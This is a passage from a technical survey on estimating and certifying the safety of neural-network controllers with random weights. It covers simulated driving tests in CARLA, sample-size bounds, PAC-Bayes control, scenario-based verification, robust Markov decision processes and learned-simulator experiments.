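Anyone who needs safety to be certain therefore has to check that the running controller rejects draws outside the safe weight set. The file list in Lechner and colleagues' published code includes the three environments, the verification programs and the trained weights, but no separate program that runs a controller with rejection.

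## Simulated safety estimates for a driving controller that averages its weights

The proofs so far need a mathematical model of the plant, and nobody has a usable one for a car that steers by camera through changing weather. But an analyst can run such a car in a simulator many times and count the safe runs. In 2020, Michelmore and colleagues presented work that did this for Bayesian steering controllers in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with realistic images. They estimate the probability that a whole drive is safe when the controller averages over its weights before it acts. They also estimate a probability over random weights, but only for a single moment.

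### Driving through a roundabout

The controllers are versions of PilotNet, an Nvidia network that turns a camera image into a steering angle. Michelmore and colleagues shrank the images to 64 × 48 grey pixels and divided the steering range into intervals, so the network picks an interval instead of an exact angle. Only the last few layers have random weights. One controller got its weight distribution from Monte Carlo dropout, which switched off 8 to 10 per cent of the units in those layers, a rate reached during training. The second used variational inference, and the third used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

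In one scenario the car starts about 10 metres from a roundabout and has to take the first exit without crossing marked boundaries. CARLA's autopilot supplied the training drives, all of them at noon in clear weather. Falconmore (2022), in *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety*, gives the share of safe runs in each kind of weather. (Falconmore is the first author of the earlier paper, then publishing as Michelmore.)

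| Weight distribution | Clear | Afternoon | Rain | All weathers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.766 |
| Variational inference | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

The dropout controller was always safe in the weather it was trained in but never safe in the rain. Michelmore and colleagues expect that retraining it in all weathers would fix this, and they suggest using safety estimates like these to decide where to collect more data.

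### Stopping before an obstacle

In the other scenario, a stationary vehicle blocks the road 40 metres ahead. All three controllers always avoided it in the place and weather they had trained for, but the controller fitted by variational inference never avoided it in an unfamiliar place.

Michelmore and colleagues then added a warning system based on how strongly random draws of the weights agree with the chosen action. If less than 70 per cent of the distribution agrees, the car slows down and alerts the driver. Below 60 per cent, it brakes and signals the driver to take over. The car also slows down when the mutual information exceeds 0.45, which happens when individual draws give confident but conflicting predictions. The system raised the share of safe runs in the unfamiliar place from 0.00 to 0.90. In the familiar place the share stayed at 1.00, and the system never called on the driver.

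The increase to 0.90 is a large gain in safety, but it is little evidence of whether the car reaches a goal. A car that brakes and waits for its driver counts as safe here but would fail in a reach-avoid problem. Michelmore and colleagues don't report how many of the safe runs in the unfamiliar place ended with the car past the obstacle.

### What each probability ranges over

Their probability for a whole drive, which they call probabilistic safety, is

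$$\eta_1 = \Pr\big[\,x_k \in X \text{ for all } k \le T\,\big],$$

where $X$ is the set of safe states and $T$ the time horizon. The controller is a fixed function $\pi$ from images to actions. In the experiments $\pi(o)$ is the most likely class for the image $o$, and Michelmore and colleagues point out that this makes it deterministic. So $\eta_1$ ranges over traffic, weather, sensor noise and anything else that varies in the environment. The weight distribution affects it only by determining $\pi$.

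Decision confidence, the quantity behind the warnings, is

$$\eta_2 = \Pr_{w \sim p(w)}\big[\,|\pi_w(o_k) - \pi(o_k)| \le \epsilon\,\big],$$

where $o_k$ is the image at step $k$ and $\epsilon$ is a small steering angle. Here the weights are random and everything else is fixed. The draws never steer the car, since the program uses them only to measure agreement.

Neither number is a per-episode or per-step reach-avoid probability. $\eta_1$ has no goal region, and it describes the averaged controller, whose results can differ completely from those of a controller that acts on single draws. $\eta_2$ doesn't involve the car's later states.

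Multiplying the confidences along a drive doesn't give the probability that a controller with sampled weights is safe. Suppose that 70 per cent of the distribution picks the same class as $\pi$ at each of 100 images along the car's path. A controller that redraws its weights at every step then follows $\pi$ all the way with probability $0.7^{100}$, which is practically zero. For a controller that keeps one draw throughout, the probability can be anywhere from 0, if every draw disagrees with $\pi$ at some image, to 0.7, if the same draws agree with $\pi$ at every image. A car that leaves the path of $\pi$ may also still be safe. At an obstacle that splits the distribution evenly between left and right, confidence is about 0.5 and the car brakes, although any single draw would have steered it past.

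Lechner and colleagues later listed this work under finite-horizon safety for Bayesian controllers in a feedback loop, and noted that its guarantees are only statistical. That description is accurate, but they define a Bayesian controller as one that draws weights and acts on them, and they don't mention that the tested cars took the most likely class. A reader who knows the experiments only from this summary could mistake 0.91 for the safety of a car that samples its weights. Wicker and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, instead give bounds for a plant model with per-step sampling.

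### How many weight draws make one decision

Computing the most likely class exactly would require the whole weight distribution, which a program can only approximate with a finite number of draws. Michelmore and colleagues don't state how many draws they used per image. The pseudocode for the warning system in Falconmore's thesis takes the number of draws as an input, but Falconmore gives no value for it.

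In an earlier study, *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) drove a car around a track in a simpler simulator. They passed every camera image through the network 128 times with different dropout masks, at about six images per second. The car used the class predicted most often. A second version of the network output an angle directly, and the car used the mean angle.

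A vote of 128 draws nearly always gives the same result when the distribution clearly favours one class. If 60 per cent of draws prefer one of two classes, the vote goes against that class about 1 per cent of the time. At 55 per cent, it does so about 13 per cent of the time. At an exact tie, each class is equally likely to win, however many draws are taken. A car that takes new draws for every image would therefore behave at an evenly split obstacle as it would under per-step sampling, which succeeded in the dodge task with probability 0.109. On a real road the tie would probably not last, because the view changes as soon as the car moves to one side.

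Two design choices affect how much randomness is left. The program can reuse the same set of draws for every image, which makes its decisions deterministic once it has chosen the set. This is a natural choice with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, where the weight distribution is a finite list and the controller may be able to use all of it. The program can also average the class probabilities instead of counting votes, which can change the decision. If two draws give "left" a probability of 0.51 and a third is certain of "right", the majority vote is "left", but "right" has the higher average probability, at 0.66.

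A remark in the 2020 paper suggests that some weight randomness affected the steering. Michelmore and colleagues attribute the weaker result for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to its wide variance, which they say sent more trajectories outside the boundary. Variance in the weights can't spread the paths of an exactly deterministic controller. It could spread paths if the controller took a vote over a finite number of weight samples, or indirectly, by producing near-ties that tiny differences between images can break.

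Leftover randomness doesn't invalidate the estimated safety, because every simulated run includes it. The count of safe runs estimates the safety of the controller as programmed, with 128 draws per image. Rerunning the network with 10 draws per image would test a different controller.

### How many runs an estimate needs

Suppose that $n$ independent runs each succeed with probability $p$, and let $\hat p$ be the share that succeeded. Hoeffding's inequality gives

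$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat p - p| > \theta\,\big] \le 2e^{-2n\theta^2} .$$

Setting the right-hand side to at most $\gamma$ and solving for $n$ gives the condition that Michelmore and colleagues use,

$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\,\log\frac{2}{\gamma} ,$$

with the natural logarithm. For a margin of $\theta = 0.05$ and a 1 per cent chance of exceeding it, $n$ must be greater than $5.298/0.005 \approx 1{,}059.7$, so 1,060 runs are enough. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs, while cutting $\gamma$ from 0.01 to 0.001 takes only 1,521.

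The formula doesn't depend on how complicated the car, the network or the road is. The analyst can also fix $n$ in advance and spread the runs over many machines. Falconmore reports that a safety test like the one at the roundabout took about an hour and a half on one desktop graphics card.

Michelmore and colleagues attach a margin of 0.05 to their estimates but give neither $\gamma$ nor the number of runs, so the confidence level is unknown. For a different turn, Falconmore mentions 273 runs and a margin of 7.5 per cent. The formula then gives $\gamma \approx 0.093$, or about 91 per cent confidence.

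Unlike a certified lower bound, $\hat p - \theta$ can exceed the true probability, though with probability at most $\gamma$. The formula is also loose near 1. If all 1,060 runs succeed, it supports only the claim that $p$ is at least 0.95. A direct calculation gives a tighter bound of $0.01^{1/1060} \approx 0.9957$, because a controller with a lower $p$ would have less than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in every run. A controller at this bound would still fail in about one of every 230 drives.

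Decision confidence is harder to estimate to the same standard, because the car has to do it for every image while driving. With 128 draws and $\gamma = 0.01$, the margin is about 0.14. The thresholds for slowing down and for braking are only 0.10 apart, so the car would often brake when it should only slow down, or the reverse.

### The scheme that the program runs

Simulation works for any sampling scheme because it requires independent runs but not the Markov property. As with a plant model, the program estimates $P_{\text{episode}}$ if it draws the weights before the loop over time steps and $P_{\text{step}}$ if it draws them inside the loop. For the averaged controller, the program draws many sets of weights at each time step and combines the outputs they produce. The sample-size formula holds in all three cases, but each program estimates only the probability for its own sampling scheme.

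Michelmore and colleagues warn against judging a controller by recordings of another, because what the car sees depends on all its earlier decisions. One controller may therefore rarely meet the situations that another creates. Changing when the weights are drawn changes the car's decisions, and so the situations it meets, even if the network stays the same.

### More runs cannot replace more draws

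An analyst who estimates $P_{\text{episode}}$ by drawing $K$ sets of weights and simulating $M$ runs with each would be mistaken to treat the result as $KM$ independent runs. Runs that share weights are not independent with respect to $P_{\text{episode}}$, because a bad draw makes failure more likely in all $M$ of its runs.

Let $R_w$ be the probability of success with the weights fixed at $w$. For a given draw, the share of successes in $M$ runs has mean $R_w$ and variance $R_w(1 - R_w)/M$. The law of total variance adds the variance of $R_w$ itself, and averaging over $K$ independent draws divides the sum by $K$:

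$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat P) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{KM}, \qquad \sigma_B^2 = \mathrm{Var}(R_w), \quad \sigma_W^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[R_w(1 - R_w)\big] .$$

Increasing $M$, the number of runs per draw, shrinks only the within-draw part of the variance and leaves the between-draw part, $\sigma_B^2/K$, unchanged. If only the weights are random, each draw either always succeeds or always fails, so repeating a run with the same weights adds no information.

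For example, suppose 80 per cent of draws succeed with probability 0.95 and the other 20 per cent with probability 0.20. The true per-episode probability is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.80$. The between-draw variance is $0.8 \times 0.15^2 + 0.2 \times 0.60^2 = 0.09$, and the within-draw variance is $0.8 \times 0.0475 + 0.2 \times 0.16 = 0.07$.

| Weight draws ($K$) | Runs per draw ($M$) | Total runs | Standard deviation of the estimate |
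|---|---|---|---|
| 1,060 | 1 | 1,060 | 0.012 |
| 106 | 10 | 1,060 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 106 | 1,060 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 10,600 | 106,000 | 0.095 |

With 10 draws and 106 runs of each, the estimate falls within 0.05 of the truth only about 30 per cent of the time, although an analyst might quote that margin with 99 per cent confidence. Getting that close essentially requires exactly two of the ten draws to be bad. About 11 per cent of the time, none of the ten is bad and the estimate is near 0.95.

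The sample-size formula still works if $n$ counts draws instead of runs, because the $K$ success rates are independent and lie between 0 and 1. Ten draws then give a margin of 0.51 at 99 per cent confidence, which is too wide to be useful. Drawing weights usually takes almost no computation compared with simulating a drive, so for a fixed number of runs it is best to draw new weights for each one. Repeating some runs with the same weights is worthwhile if the analyst also wants to know whether failures come from a few bad draws or from chance events that could affect any draw, since one run per draw can't separate the two.

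The between-draw part disappears if the weight distribution is a finite list and the analyst tests every network on it equally often, because chance no longer determines which networks are tested. The estimate then holds for that list, which may be a poor approximation of the posterior.

Michelmore and colleagues avoid this mistake because their car doesn't act on one draw of the weights per run. But the same arithmetic applies to their weather conditions. A margin of 0.05 covers chance variation between runs in the three conditions they simulated. The dropout controller's results in those conditions were 1.00, 0.74 and 0.00, which average 0.58. If those conditions were a random sample of the weather the car will meet, that average would have a standard error of about 0.30, and more runs in the same three conditions would barely reduce it.

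## Guarantees for a controller drawn once and then kept

Tests in three kinds of weather are not enough to predict how a car will perform in a fourth. PAC-Bayes control, a method from statistical learning theory, uses a larger sample of environments to bound the average failure rate in new ones. It was designed for controllers with random weights and suits per-episode sampling.

### Bounding the cost in new environments

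Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, use the word environment for anything outside the robot, such as a field of obstacles, a gust of wind or an object to pick up. In slightly changed notation, their main theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}_{E \sim \mathcal{D}}\, \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\big[C(w; E)\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\big[C(w; E_i)\big] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0) + \log\frac{2\sqrt{N}}{\delta}}{2N}} .$$

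- $E$ is an environment from an unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $E_1, \dots, E_N$ are the training environments, which are independent draws from $\mathcal{D}$.
- $C(w; E)$ is the cost, between 0 and 1, of one episode in $E$ with weights $w$.
- $p$ is the weight distribution, which the designer may choose after seeing the training environments. The designer must fix the prior $p_0$ beforehand.
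- $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0) = \int p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{p_0(w)}\, dw$ measures how far $p$ has moved from the prior. It is 0 if they are equal.
- $\delta$ limits the risk of an unlucky training set. The inequality holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of training environments.

If a failed episode has cost 1 and a successful one has cost 0, the left-hand side is the probability of failure, averaged over environments and weights. The first term on the right is the failure rate on the training environments, averaged over weights. The square-root term penalizes fitting those environments too closely, and it shrinks as $N$ grows.

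In one experiment by Majumdar and colleagues, a simulated vehicle drives at a constant 2.5 metres per second among 20 to 40 cylinders and steers using a depth sensor with 20 rays. An episode fails if the vehicle hits something within 100 steps. The researchers placed a uniform prior on 50 controllers and chose the distribution over them that minimised the bound, with $\delta = 0.01$. They then estimated the true failure rate by testing in 100,000 new environments.

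| Training environments | Bound on failure rate | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.178 | 0.087 |
| 500 | 0.135 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.083 |

More training environments hardly improved the controller, but they brought the bound much closer to the truth. (The figures come from a tighter form of the theorem, which finds the largest true cost compatible with the training cost instead of adding a square root.)

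A controller trained in 1,000 simulated environments, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6 per cent, succeeded in 18 of 20 flights on a real drone. Twenty flights are a weak check because 18 successes are compatible with any true success rate from about 68 to 99 per cent.

The guarantee assumes that new environments come from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$ as the training environments. Majumdar and colleagues relax this assumption by allowing the test distribution to differ from $\mathcal{D}$ by a limited amount. In a version of the obstacle task with larger cylinders at test time, training on 5,000 environments gave a guaranteed success rate of 80.3 per cent and a measured rate of 91.8 per cent.

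### When the robot draws its controller

$C(w; E)$ is the cost of running one $w$ over the whole horizon, so the theorem concerns per-episode sampling. The program that estimates the training cost likewise draws many weight vectors and runs each one through complete episodes. Majumdar and colleagues specify this only through their formulas, without an instruction for the deployed robot, so an engineer who skips the definition could easily redraw the weights at every step.

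Their other simulated experiment couldn't reveal such a mistake because the network makes only one decision per episode, so sampling its weights per episode is the same as sampling them per step. The network, which has Gaussian weights in its last layers, maps a view of an object to a position and wrist angle, and the arm then carries out the grasp without using the network again. The guaranteed success rate was 70.6 per cent, and the arm picked up 82.0 per cent of 1,000 new objects.

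The theorem can be adapted to per-step sampling by treating the whole sequence of $T$ draws as one hypothesis, but this multiplies the KL term by $T$ and gives a weak bound. In the obstacle experiment, the KL term for a single draw is at most $\log 50 \approx 3.9$, so with 100 training environments the penalty is at most 0.24. With 100 independent draws per episode, the penalty could reach 1.41, which would make the bound useless because a failure rate cannot exceed 1. Even with 10,000 environments, the penalty for 100 draws could still reach 0.14, compared with 0.03 for a single draw. The training cost would also need to be measured again with the weights redrawn at each step.

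The theorem doesn't cover an averaged controller either. Majumdar and colleagues leave deterministic controllers to future work and mention majority voting, which PAC-Bayes theorists use for classifiers. But voting at every step can produce a path that no single controller would take, so the voting controller may have a high cost even if the individual controllers have a low average cost.

*Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) lists several successors from 2021 to 2023 that use PAC-Bayes bounds to certify robot controllers, train them, or both. It describes the bounded quantity as the expected performance of a predictor sampled from the posterior. Another survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), notes that data within a reinforcement learning episode are correlated, which makes such bounds harder to apply. Majumdar and colleagues avoid this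 problem by counting a whole environment as one data point. The choice of prior leaves more room for improvement. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) recommends priors that depend on earlier data, which can start closer to the final distribution and so reduce the penalty.

### Model-checking one draw at a time

A PAC-Bayes bound limits an average over controllers, so it can hold even when a few of them are terrible, if many others are good. Scenario-based verification instead bounds the share of draws that are good enough.

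*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a drone that carries a load through a valley. The model is a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities depend on parameters, such as how strongly the wind blows in each zone. The weather can change during the day, but the parameters that govern it stay fixed. Badings and colleagues draw $N$ sets of parameters independently. Each set gives an ordinary Markov decision process, and a model checker, a program that computes probabilities in such models, finds the drone's best chance of reaching its target safely. A draw satisfies the specification if this chance is at least a threshold $\lambda$, here 0.9.

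Let $F$ be the unknown probability that a new draw satisfies the specification, and suppose that $k$ of the $N$ draws violated it. With confidence $\beta$, $F$ is at least the number $t$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i} (1-t)^i\, t^{N-i} = \frac{1-\beta}{N} .$$

For 20 violations in 100 draws and 99 per cent confidence, this gives $t = 0.622$. The formula is conservative. When the threshold is fixed in advance, the number of violations follows a binomial distribution, and the standard exact bound, with $1 - \beta$ on the right-hand side, gives about 0.69.

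The analyst can also set $\lambda$ after sampling, to the worst value among the draws, so that none violates it. The bound is then $(1-\beta)^{1/N}$. The analyst needs 459 draws to show with 99 per cent confidence that a new draw has a 0.99 probability of doing at least as well as the worst of them.

The number of draws doesn't depend on the size of the model or on how many parameters it has. The drone's model has 900 parameters and about 10,000 states, and 5,000 draws took 9.5 minutes. If all weather conditions are equally likely, then with 99.99 per cent confidence the drone can reach its target with probability at least 0.9 on at least 90.6 per cent of days. With a prevailing wind, that share fell to about 77 per cent. (The paper gives both 1,000 and 5,000 as the number of draws behind these results. The distance between its lower and upper bounds fits 5,000.)

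The drone's operator is assumed to know the day's parameters and may choose a different strategy each day. This assumption is too generous if the controller can't observe the parameters. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* seeks guarantees for a single policy across draws. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, go further by dropping the assumption that the analyst knows the transition probabilities in each sampled environment. They estimate these probabilities from recorded trajectories, with margins for error, and compute a lower bound on the policy's performance in each environment.

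On a drone benchmark with 300 environments for verification, they guaranteed a success probability of 0.7100, while the true value in the worst of those environments was 0.7110. With 99 per cent confidence, the success probability would fall below the guarantee in at most 2.7 per cent of new environments, and in tests it did so in about 0.3 per cent. If they had known the 300 environments exactly, the standard formula would have given a bound of 1.5 per cent, so learning from trajectories weakened the bound only slightly here. However, they used up to a million trajectories per environment, which is realistic only in simulation.

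### From weather parameters to controller weights

To apply this method to a controller with random weights, the analyst samples the weights $w$ instead of the weather, which Badings and colleagues sample. Some steps are easier because the weight distribution is known and sampling from it takes very little computation. The network also fixes the action in every state, so the analyst does not have to search for the best strategy. Each draw gives a Markov chain, for which the analyst checks $R_w(x_0)$, the reach-avoid probability with the weights held at $w$.

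The state space is harder to handle, because the model checker needs a finite number of states and a robot's position and speed vary continuously. The analyst can use a grid and the recursion for fixed weights to compute a certified lower bound on $R_w(x_0)$, and count a draw as satisfying only if this bound reaches $\lambda$. Some draws that meet the requirement then count as violations, which lowers $t$ but keeps it valid. Simulation can replace the grid, because Schnitzer and colleagues show that any method works if it gives a lower bound for one environment with a stated confidence. Their theorem accounts for the chance that some of these bounds are wrong.

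Badings and colleagues also assume that the same transitions are possible under all parameters, with only the probabilities changing. A deterministic controller usually breaks this assumption, since two draws of the weights can send the robot to different places. The counting argument still holds without the assumption, as long as the analyst can evaluate each draw on its own.

If the random weights belong to a model of the plant, the controller has to stay the same across all draws. Choosing the best controller separately for each $w$ would give it information it won't have in use.

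### Adding up cells of weights

Both methods so far leave a small chance that the bound is wrong because the sample was unlucky. A certified lower bound has to account for every weight vector, including those that nobody drew. To get one, the analyst can divide the weights into cells $W_1, \dots, W_m$ that don't overlap, and prove for each cell a number $L_i$ such that $R_w(x_0) \ge L_i$ for every $w$ in it. If $q_i$ is the probability of drawing weights from $W_i$, then

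$$P_{\text{episode}}(x_0) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \int_{W_i} p(w)\, R_w(x_0)\, dw \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i L_i .$$

The proof just splits the integral. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same kind of split to bound the average output of a Bayesian network for a set of inputs. A safe weight set is the special case of a cell with $L_i = 1$, although a cell here only has to be safe while the weights stay fixed.

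For example, if the car that had to be at least 6 from the centre after ten steps draws its weight $w$ uniformly between −1 and 1 and keeps it, the car ends at $10w$. It gets past the obstacle when $w$ is at least 0.6 or at most −0.6, which has probability 0.4. With eight cells of width 0.25, only the outermost cell on each side contains no failures, so the bound is 0.25. With twenty cells of width 0.1, the bound equals the true probability, 0.4.

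A network has far more weights, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of weights. Ten random weights with four intervals each give about a million cells. Splitting each of the 708 weights of the small puck model into just two intervals would give about $10^{213}$ cells. The analyst can skip most of these and certify a limited number of boxes, but then faces the same trade-off between narrow and wide boxes as with the plant models.

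Experience with Markov models is similar. Badings and colleagues compare their sampling method with published results from parameter lifting, which certifies regions of the parameter space. They say that parameter lifting can't handle more than tens of parameters, whereas their method handled 900. Exact answers are hard to compute even for a single prediction. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) notes that checking whether one weight vector is safe is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

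Cells therefore make sense mainly when few weights are random, for instance in a network where only the last layer is Bayesian and that layer is very small. If the weight distribution is over a finite list of vectors, each vector can be its own cell.

### Two meanings of 0.99

A per-episode probability of 0.99 can describe very different collections of controllers. It might be that 99 per cent of the controllers drawn always succeed and the rest always fail, or that every controller succeeds in 99 per cent of episodes and fails in the others because of noise in the plant. The average of $R_w$ is 0.99 in both cases.

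The difference matters when a controller keeps the same sampled weights for more than one episode. Suppose a manufacturer installs controllers in 1,000 vehicles, drawing each controller's weights once at installation, and each vehicle then makes 200 trips. The table gives expected numbers.

| | 99% of draws always succeed | Every draw succeeds 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failed trips out of 200,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
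| Vehicles without any failure | 990 | 134 |
| Failures if a vehicle retires after its first | 10 | 866 |

In the first case, ten vehicles fail on every trip and the others never do, so the figure of 0.99 does not describe the risk to the owners of those ten. In the second case, all vehicles are equally reliable, and most eventually fail.

If each vehicle drew new weights before every trip, the first case would become the second, since every trip would carry an independent 1 per cent risk. If the manufacturer drew once and copied the weights to all 1,000 vehicles, the first case would give a 99 per cent chance that no vehicle ever fails and a 1 per cent chance that every vehicle fails on every trip. All of these arrangements use the same weights throughout an episode, so the term "per-episode" doesn't distinguish them.

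Both cases can satisfy the same PAC-Bayes bound, because it limits only the average failure rate. That still limits the share of draws that fail often. If the average failure rate is at most 0.01, then at most 10 per cent of draws can fail on a tenth or more of their trips. Scenario-based verification gives two numbers, a success probability $\lambda$ and a lower bound $t$ on the share of draws that reach it. The first case corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ and $t = 0.99$, and the second to $\lambda = 0.99$ and $t = 1$. The two numbers also imply that the average success probability is at least $\lambda t$. For Badings and colleagues' drone this is $0.9 \times 0.906 \approx 0.815$, which is much less informative than the pair.

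### Testing a controller after the draw

Once a vehicle has drawn its weights, its controller is an ordinary network that the manufacturer can test before anyone uses it. If the plant model is good enough, the recursion for fixed weights gives a certified lower bound for this controller. Otherwise the manufacturer can simulate the controller, and 459 independent runs without a failure show, with 99 per cent confidence, that it succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time in simulation.

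Much shorter tests help if controllers differ a lot. Suppose that 95 per cent of draws fail once in 1,000 trips and 5 per cent fail once in 10 trips, so that the average failure rate is 0.6 per cent. The manufacturer tests each draw on 50 trips and rejects it if it fails on any of them. About 90 per cent of draws pass, and about 0.03 per cent of those are bad ones. The failure rate of the installed controllers falls to 0.1 per cent. If all draws were equally reliable, the same test would reject some at random without lowering the failure rate.

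Keeping only the draws that pass a test also changes the weight distribution, so a guarantee for the original distribution no longer applies directly. If a share $a$ of draws passes, their average failure rate is at most $1/a$ times the original rate, so the bound weakens as fewer draws pass.

This kind of screening isn't possible under per-step sampling. The manufacturer can test the randomised program as a whole, but there is no single draw to reject because the program samples new weights at every step.

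### Fixed and time-varying uncertainty

In robust Markov decision processes, an imagined opponent called nature picks the worst transition probabilities. Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* calls the game stationary if nature picks once and time-varying if nature picks again at every step. The paper is a short version of work that led to their 2005 article.

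For a given controller, the worst-case cost in the time-varying game is at least as high as in the stationary one, because nature could always repeat its first choice. Nilim and El Ghaoui estimate the set of possible transition probabilities by assuming that the true ones are constant, which makes the statistics easier. They then solve the time-varying game by backward recursion, because the stationary one seems too hard. The result is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case cost in the stationary game, which is the cost they care about.

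This argument works only for worst cases, so it can't justify a per-step certificate for a fixed plant. For the machine that moves one step left or right, the table compares the probability of success when the weight is random with the probability when nature picks the weight.

| Task | Random, kept | Random, redrawn | Worst case, fixed | Worst case, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge the obstacle | 1 | 0.109 | 1 | 0 |
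| Stay in the corridor | 0 | 0.976 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column arise because nature can alternate between left and right in the dodge and always go right in the corridor. These zeros are valid lower bounds for every other column, but the 0.976 for redrawn weights is not.

*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002; journal version 2005) identified the assumption that makes the worst-case recursion exact. Iyengar calls this assumption rectangularity, meaning that nature's choice in one state and time step doesn't limit its choices elsewhere. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) studies more generally which uncertainty sets allow such recursions.

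A controller with one weight for all positions violates this assumption, and the dodge shows the effect of ignoring this. Suppose nature must fix its choices in advance but may choose separately for each position. It can pick "right" at 0 and "left" at 1, so the car moves back and forth until it hits the obstacle. These fixed choices do as much damage as choices that could be revised later. With a single weight for all positions, nature can't combine choices this way, and the car always gets past. Iyengar himself warns that rectangularity isn't always appropriate.

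Nilim and El Ghaoui also prove that the gap between their two games shrinks to zero as the horizon grows if later costs are discounted. A reach-avoid probability has no discount, because a crash at step 100 counts as much as one at step 1.

The 2024 survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes multi-environment models, which are closer to a single draw of the weights. In these models, nature picks one complete set of transition probabilities from a finite list at the start. An analyst can easily check a given controller against a short list by evaluating it once for each entry. Finding the best controller, which may need memory and randomness, is much harder. Schnitzer and colleagues note that finding even the best controller without memory is NP-hard for just two known environments.

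Memory can also weaken the guarantee. The usual method for analysing a controller with memory copies each state once for every possible content of the memory. The analysis then allows different transition probabilities for different copies of the same state, which turns fixed uncertainty back into changing uncertainty. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that the resulting bounds are overly conservative, and they restrict their experiments to policies without memory.

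## Experiments that compare the two schemes in learned simulators and planners

Engineers often train a controller inside a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts how the plant will respond to each action. A simulator with random weights can also sample them once per episode or at every step, and a few researchers have tried both. They measured reward instead of certified safety, and most of the controllers they tested had fixed weights.

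### Two video games in a learned simulator

In *Dropout's Dream Land*, Wellmer and Kwok (2021) trained controllers for two video games. In a version of *Doom*, the player dodges fireballs and scores a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100. In a racing game, a car has 1,000 steps to cover as much new track as possible.

One network compresses each screen image into a short list of numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one step to the next, learns from recorded play to predict the next list, the reward and whether the game ends. The controller has one layer and fixed weights. It trains entirely on these predictions and plays the actual game only in the final test.

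The randomness comes from dropout in the recurrent network. The dropout rate is 0.05 while the network learns from the recordings and 0.1 while the controller trains in it. Wellmer and Kwok compared drawing one dropout mask per simulated episode with drawing a new mask at every step. They also tried new masks at every step in a simulator that had learned without dropout. The last three rows of the table come from other experiments in the same paper. Each entry gives the mean score in the actual game and its standard deviation.

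| Simulator used for training | Doom | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| One mask per episode | 786 ± 469 | 601 ± 197 |
| New mask at every step | 933 ± 552 | 625 ± 289 |
| New mask at every step, learned without dropout | 339 ± 90 | −43 ± 52 |
| Average over 10 masks at every step | 798 ± 464 | −56 ± 31 |
| No dropout at all | 849 ± 499 | 399 ± 135 |
| (Random actions, no training) | 210 ± 108 | −50 ± 38 |

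New masks at every step gave the higher score in both games. The large standard deviations describe how much one controller's score varies between test episodes, of which there were 1,000 for *Doom* and 100 for racing. The 147-point difference in *Doom* is more than six times its standard error of about 23. In racing, the 24-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 35, so it could easily be due to chance.

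The *Doom* result is still limited because each score comes from a single controller, the best one from its training run. Another run with different random numbers might have produced a better or worse controller. A thousand test episodes are convincing evidence that one controller beats another, but not that per-step masks usually produce better controllers.

### Many environments or one noisy one

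Wellmer and Kwok attribute the advantage of per-step masks to the greater variety of masks used in training. In each round of training, 64 candidate controllers play 16 episodes each. Sampling one mask per episode gives 1,024 masks per round, while sampling a new one at every step can give more than a million. A controller that has to succeed under so many versions of the simulator can't rely on the errors of any one of them.

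That count treats every mask as a separate environment, which is natural when a mask lasts for a whole episode. If the simulator redraws the mask at every step, the state (including the hidden state) follows a single Markov process whose transition probabilities are averages over masks, so one could equally say that the controller trained in one noisy environment. No mask then lasts long enough for its errors to build up in one direction, so the controller also trains less on persistent errors like those of an inaccurate simulator of a fixed game.

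Noise alone doesn't explain the scores, though. When Wellmer and Kwok added a little Gaussian noise to the state predicted by the simulator without dropout, the racing score rose from 399 to 455, but more noise lowered it to 147. Both scores with noise are well below the scores with masks.

In the racing task, varying the masks mattered far more than how often they were redrawn. A controller trained in the same dropout simulator with all units switched on scored −36, about as badly as random actions. Using one mask per episode raised the score by 637 points, and redrawing the mask at every step added only 24 more. Averaging over masks at every step failed completely, as did keeping all units on.

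### Swapping networks that have a memory

The ranking reversed when Wellmer and Kwok replaced the masks with two separately trained recurrent networks. Picking one network per episode gave a racing score of 398, about the same as a single network without dropout, while picking one at every step gave −78.

Their explanation is that each network learns its own way of storing information in its hidden state. When the simulator switches networks in the middle of an episode, the new network has to continue from a hidden state that it can't interpret. Masks avoid most of this problem because they are variations of one network, and training with dropout makes that network work under many of them. (During that training, the mask stays fixed for each recorded sequence, so the simulator copes with per-step masks even though it never practised with them.)

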